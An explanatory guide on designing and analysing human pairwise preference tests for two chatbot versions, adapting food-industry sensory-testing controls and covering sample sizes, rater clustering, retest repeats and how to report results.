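A limit of 1 is loose for two versions that people might see side by side. The stricter limit is practical only if the developer can name the likely difference, such as a more formal tone. Reading a few dozen pairs of answers before choosing a test is therefore worthwhile. However, a 2-AFC test on formality can't rule out other differences.

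The discrimination test should have its own raters. ASTM bars trained and experienced discrimination panelists from preference tests, and people who have just spent half an hour looking for differences are no longer typical users. Jepsen and Jensen used the same listeners for both tasks, but they randomised the task order and, where possible, avoided giving anyone the same comparison in both. With separate groups, the developer should recruit from the same pool and use the same kinds of prompts, or the two results won't apply to the same situation.

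### Hide the source and balance the order

In a food test, the researcher labels samples with random three-digit numbers, uses identical containers and prepares everything out of sight. ASTM also warns that preparing one sample earlier can cause small differences in temperature. Chatbot answers should have the same font and layout and appear at the same speed, because a rater may recognise a model by how fast it writes.

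A separate group of raters can try to guess which version wrote each answer. With 200 independent guesses, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60 percent accuracy from chance, but not 53 percent.

Each version should appear first in half of the comparisons. The software should save the order with every vote, since the developer can't measure an order effect without that record.

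### A design with 100 raters

Each of 100 raters judges 20 pairs, in random order apart from the repeats.

| Type of pair | Per rater | Total judgments | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version against new (target pairs) | 12 | 1,200 | Preference margin |
| Same-system pairs | 3 | 300 | Ties and order effects when neither version can win |
| Target pairs repeated with sides swapped | 3 | 300 | Retest agreement |
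| Pairs with an obvious difference | 2 | 200 | Attention |

The 1,200 target judgments could cover 300 pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair and two of them seeing each order. This design uses many prompts and shows whether people agree about particular answers. About half of the same-system pairs should come from each version.

The repeats are hard to fit into one sitting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a pair and its repeat, which is impossible in a session of only 20 items. A second session a few days later is a better place for the repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a gap of three days. However, some raters won't return, and those who do may be more careful than the rest.

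In each obvious pair, one answer might respond to a completely different question. Two such pairs can't identify every careless rater. Suppose 10 of the 100 raters click at random and the other 90 get 3 percent of obvious pairs wrong. Excluding everyone who gets either pair wrong would remove seven or eight of the random clickers and about five of the careful raters.

### What the answers can detect

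If all 300 same-system answers are independent, the study has a 90 percent chance of detecting an order effect that gives the first position about 59 percent of the choices (by the sample-size formula used for leaderboards). If a fifth of the answers are ties, only 240 choices are left, and the first position's share would have to be about 60 percent for the study to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

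However, three answers from one person are not as informative as three answers from different people. Someone who clicked left on one same-system pair may be more likely to click left on the next. If *m* is the number of answers per rater and ρ the correlation between them, then *n* answers are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table shows what this does to the smallest share that the study has a 90 percent chance of detecting.

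| Correlation ρ | Same-system answers are worth | Detectable first-position share | Target answers are worth | Detectable share for one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 59.4% | 1,200 | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 250 | 60.3% | 571 | 56.8% |
| 0.3 | 188 | 61.8% | 279 | 59.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 66.2% | 100 | 66.2% |

The two correlations can differ because one reflects a rater's habit of choosing a side and the other reflects a rater's taste for one version. Clustering hardly affects the same-system result unless the habit is strong, but even a weak correlation halves the information in the target votes.

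Correlation between a rater's votes can change the developer's conclusion. Suppose the new version gets 52 percent of the 1,200 votes. If the votes are independent, the 90 percent interval runs from 49.6 to 54.4 percent, so the developer can say that the two versions are equally popular to within 5 points. With a correlation of 0.1, the interval runs from 48.6 to 55.4 percent. The new version still passes the non-inferiority test, but the developer can no longer claim equal popularity. At that correlation, the developer would need about 150 raters instead of 100 to have a 90 percent chance of passing the non-inferiority test.

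Raters' answers on the same-system pairs can also reveal position habits that cancel out in the average, with some raters favoring one side and others favoring the other. Among raters who pick a side in all three pairs, a quarter would pick the same side every time if they were guessing. If nearly half do so, many raters are choosing by position.

Retest agreement gives only a rough estimate of the discrimination share. If raters repeat 65 percent of their choices, the margin of error is at least 5 percentage points. Under the formula for even guessing, the discrimination share could then be anywhere from about 19 to 41 percent.

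### Choose the tie option and fix the analysis

The form could distinguish the two kinds of tie by offering both "I can't tell these apart" and "I can, but neither is better" as answers. Jeon and colleagues found that extra "no preference" answers made people more willing to call a tie, but this is not a problem if the same-system pairs offer the same answers. ASTM advises against asking more questions about the samples after the preference question, because people may adjust their later answers to fit their first choice. Putting both tie answers in the preference question avoids this.

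In the 2012 edition, ASTM tells researchers running a forced-choice test to instruct people without a preference to pick a sample at random. Those people can say in the comments that they had no preference, if they like.

Neither format shows whether the winning version is any good. ASTM points out in a separate guide that people may prefer one product to another while finding both unacceptable. If that is a realistic risk, the developer should have other raters score single answers.

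Before the first vote, the developer should write down how to count ties, how to allow for clustering, which raters to exclude and what results would justify a switch. An example in the 2012 edition shows why. A drinks company expects people to prefer a new chocolate flavour to the current one, so it plans a one-sided test. People instead choose the current flavour by 67 to 38, and the analyst reports a significant preference for it. But the planned test could only detect a preference for the new flavour. Detecting a preference in either direction requires a two-sided test, which needs stronger evidence.

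The votes also add up to 105, although only 96 people took part. If 67 is a misprint for 58, the result passes the one-sided threshold of 57 votes, but the two-sided p-value is 0.052, just short of significance.

### What each combination of results permits

In the table, "no" means that raters passed an equivalence test. "Even" means that the whole interval for the preference margin lies within the developer's limit. Chance is 50 percent agreement, counting only repeats in which the rater picked a side both times.

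| Can raters tell the versions apart? | Preference | Retest agreement | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clear majority | Above chance | People can notice the difference, and choices favour one version with some consistency |
| Yes | Clear majority | Near chance | People choose one version more often, but individual preferences are weak or changeable |
| Yes | Even | Above chance | Tastes are probably divided; consider offering both |
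| Yes | Even | Near chance | People can notice the change but have no steady preference; decide on cost or accuracy |
| No | Clear majority | Either | There may be a small preference; first rule out order effects and recognised sources |
| No | Even | Near chance | The versions are interchangeable for such raters and prompts, within the stated limits |
| No | Even | Above chance | Check whether raters remembered their answers or a few can tell the versions apart |
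| Unsettled | Any | Any | No claim about whether users would notice |
| Any | Unsettled | Any | No claim that the versions are equally popular or that one is preferred |

The results in the fifth row are compatible. A d-prime just under 0.5 would pass the stricter limit, yet if everyone liked the same version better because of that difference, it could win up to 64 percent of the votes. The row is also a reason to read the current edition of ASTM's preference standard, published in February 2025, with care. Earlier editions included a warning that the method doesn't address whether people perceive a difference, but the new one states that a significant preference "implies that the products are perceived as different". That holds only if neither presentation order nor knowledge of the source has swayed the choice.

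Agreement well below 50 percent would suggest that raters are choosing by position, since the repeats swap sides. In that case the formula for the discrimination share no longer works, and the developer should check how often raters pick each side in the same-system pairs.

### What to report

A report on this study could give the essential results in a few lines, as in this example with invented numbers. Excluding ties, the new version got 52 percent of the votes overall, 55 percent when it came first and 49 percent when it came second. Raters called a tie on 18 percent of target pairs and 21 percent of same-system pairs. In same-system pairs, they chose the first answer 53 percent of the time. After three days, they repeated 66 percent of their choices. A separate group guessed the source correctly 51 percent of the time.

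The report should also give the vote counts, margins of error that account for clustering, the limits set in advance, the number of raters excluded, and the results with and without those raters.

Current AI evaluations usually report much less. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts. The median paper reported seven of 20 details that another team would need to repeat the study.

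| Detail | ASTM's preference standard (2012 edition) | Share of the AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | Recommended in the report | 77% gave it |
| Basis for the sample size | Risks and smallest split chosen in advance | None used a power analysis |
| Statistical results | Recommended in the report | 9% gave them |
| Who the raters were | Age, gender and product use | 71% gave some description |
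| Recruitment | Criteria for choosing people | 35% named the platform |

The comparison favours the food industry because it sets that industry's rules against actual practice in AI research. Only 22 percent of the AI papers used pairwise comparisons, so the figures describe human evaluation in general. On the other hand, Mei and colleagues gave papers credit for even incomplete information. The median study had 170 samples and three raters. If those samples were independent pairwise votes, the study could reliably detect a preference only if one side won at least 62 percent of them.

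A study that followed the ASTM standard exactly still couldn't separate preferences from guesses, because the standard doesn't require same-system pairs or a discrimination test and doesn't cover repeated tests. ASTM also says researchers generally test only one pair of samples, so that one pair doesn't influence judgments of another. To keep costs down, the design above gives each rater 20 pairs, which is another reason to randomise their order.

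### The evidence for each control

Researchers have reported using few of these controls with human ratings of AI outputs, and they have rarely compared studies that used a control with studies that didn't.

| Control | Evidence | Extra cost in this design |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference set in advance | Borrowed from sensory science | None |
| Separate discrimination test | Used on AI speech, with the same raters; borrowed for chatbot text | 110 to several thousand trials |
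| Hidden source | Tested on AI text by swapping labels | Very little |
| Separate group guessing the source | Proposed | About 200 short judgments |
| Balanced and recorded order | Used on AI outputs; human results are few | None |
| Same-system pairs as a baseline | Borrowed from sensory science, with an adjustment for text | 300 judgments |
| Repeats | Tested on AI outputs in small studies | 300 judgments and a second session |
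| Obvious pairs | Similar attention checks used on AI outputs | 200 judgments |
| Tie option | Used on AI outputs; two tie answers tested on food, but this wording is only proposed | None |
| Analysis fixed in advance | Borrowed from sensory science | None |

The studies with repeat ratings are small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten people, and *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one person score some of the same AI images again after six months. Agreement between that person's two sets of scores was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most changes were by a single step. One person's scores can't show how consistent other raters are.

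### Are the extra trials worth it?

In the design with 100 raters, 800 of the 2,000 judgments are checks. If each judgment takes two minutes and raters earn $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, paying them would cost about $930. The 1,200 judgments of target pairs alone would cost $560.

A developer with a fixed budget would gain little by using all 2,000 judgments on target pairs instead of keeping some for controls. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the smallest detectable share would fall only from 56.8 to 56.2 percent, because the eighth extra answer from the same person adds much less information than the first answer from someone new.

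For a low-cost check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, which adds $250 to a $5,000 project in their example. For important datasets, they describe a full check in which raters judge 20 to 30 percent of the items again after a week or two, see reworded versions of some, and explain their reasoning in interviews. This roughly doubles the cost.

A more basic objection is that pairwise comparison is slow and expensive. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had people judge eight short texts on ten questions. Comparing every text with every other took 61 minutes per person, and scoring the texts one at a time took 26. They estimated that a properly sized study would cost €2,297 with comparisons and €69 with scores. Most of that gap comes from the estimated number of people required, 187 against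 13, which is based on five people per method and could be far off. The interviews are more useful here. Three of the five people who made comparisons found the task tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed. A long session can therefore cause the careless answers that the checks are meant to catch.

### Will raters notice the checks?

Raters who suspect a test may change their behaviour. They might call more ties when two answers look alike, or try to remember their earlier choices. They are unlikely to notice that both answers in a pair came from the same system, but they are more likely to notice a repeated pair, especially if the prompt is memorable. In pairs with an obvious winner, the worse answer should fail in an ordinary way, such as by answering the wrong question, because raters would recognise a page of nonsense as a test.

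At the end of the last session, when asking can no longer alert everyone to the repeats, the developer can ask raters what they thought the study was about and whether they had seen any pair before. If those who noticed the repeats agree with themselves much more often than the others, memory is probably inflating the result.

### Should inconsistent raters be dropped?

Three repeats are far too few to judge an individual rater's consistency. If a study dropped everyone who repeated fewer than two of three choices, it would keep half of the raters who guess every time and lose one in ten of those who normally repeat 80 percent of their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues put the minimum at 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At the rate of repetition they recommend, each rater would need to judge roughly 200 to 400 items.

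Screening people in advance doesn't look promising either. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from age, education, politics, personality and other traits, and found almost no relationship. Dropping inconsistent raters can also remove a point of view. In their harm ratings, the more variable raters were more lenient. In a preference study, it seems best to keep everyone who passes the attention checks in the main analysis and use the repeats only to describe the group.

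Training data might be different, since a developer can discard many labels and still have plenty. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MultiPref dataset with and without the comparisons raters felt least confident about. Dropping those comparisons raised the model's win rate on one automatic benchmark from 43.7 to 45.2 percent. On a second benchmark, the win rate rose from 35.6 to 36.1 percent with a correction for answer length but fell from 39.5 to 38.7 percent without it.

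Their own method did better on all three measures, at 46.6, 38.3 and 40.7 percent. It estimates how reliable each rater is, uses those estimates to infer the true preference for each pair, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. It also classified 29 percent of the pairs as ties and left them out of training, compared with 12 percent when every rater counted equally.

This method measures a rater's reliability by how well their answers fit everyone else's. Someone with consistent but unusual tastes would therefore score as unreliable, while guessers could score well if they all favoured longer answers. Huang and colleagues also found improvements with HelpSteer2, but that dataset doesn't identify its raters, so they used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping or down-weighting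 close pairs rather than from identifying reliable raters.

These results don't show what would happen if a developer removed raters who fail a retest, and Ghafouri and colleagues call the effect of such filtering on reward models an open question. Accuracy on held-out labels would be a poor measure of that effect, since Wu found that accuracy barely changes while the reward signal falls by half. A better test would be to train one chatbot on all the labels and another on the filtered set, then have new raters compare their answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. A third chatbot, trained on a set of the same size as the filtered one but with labels removed at random, would separate the effect of better labels from that of a smaller dataset.
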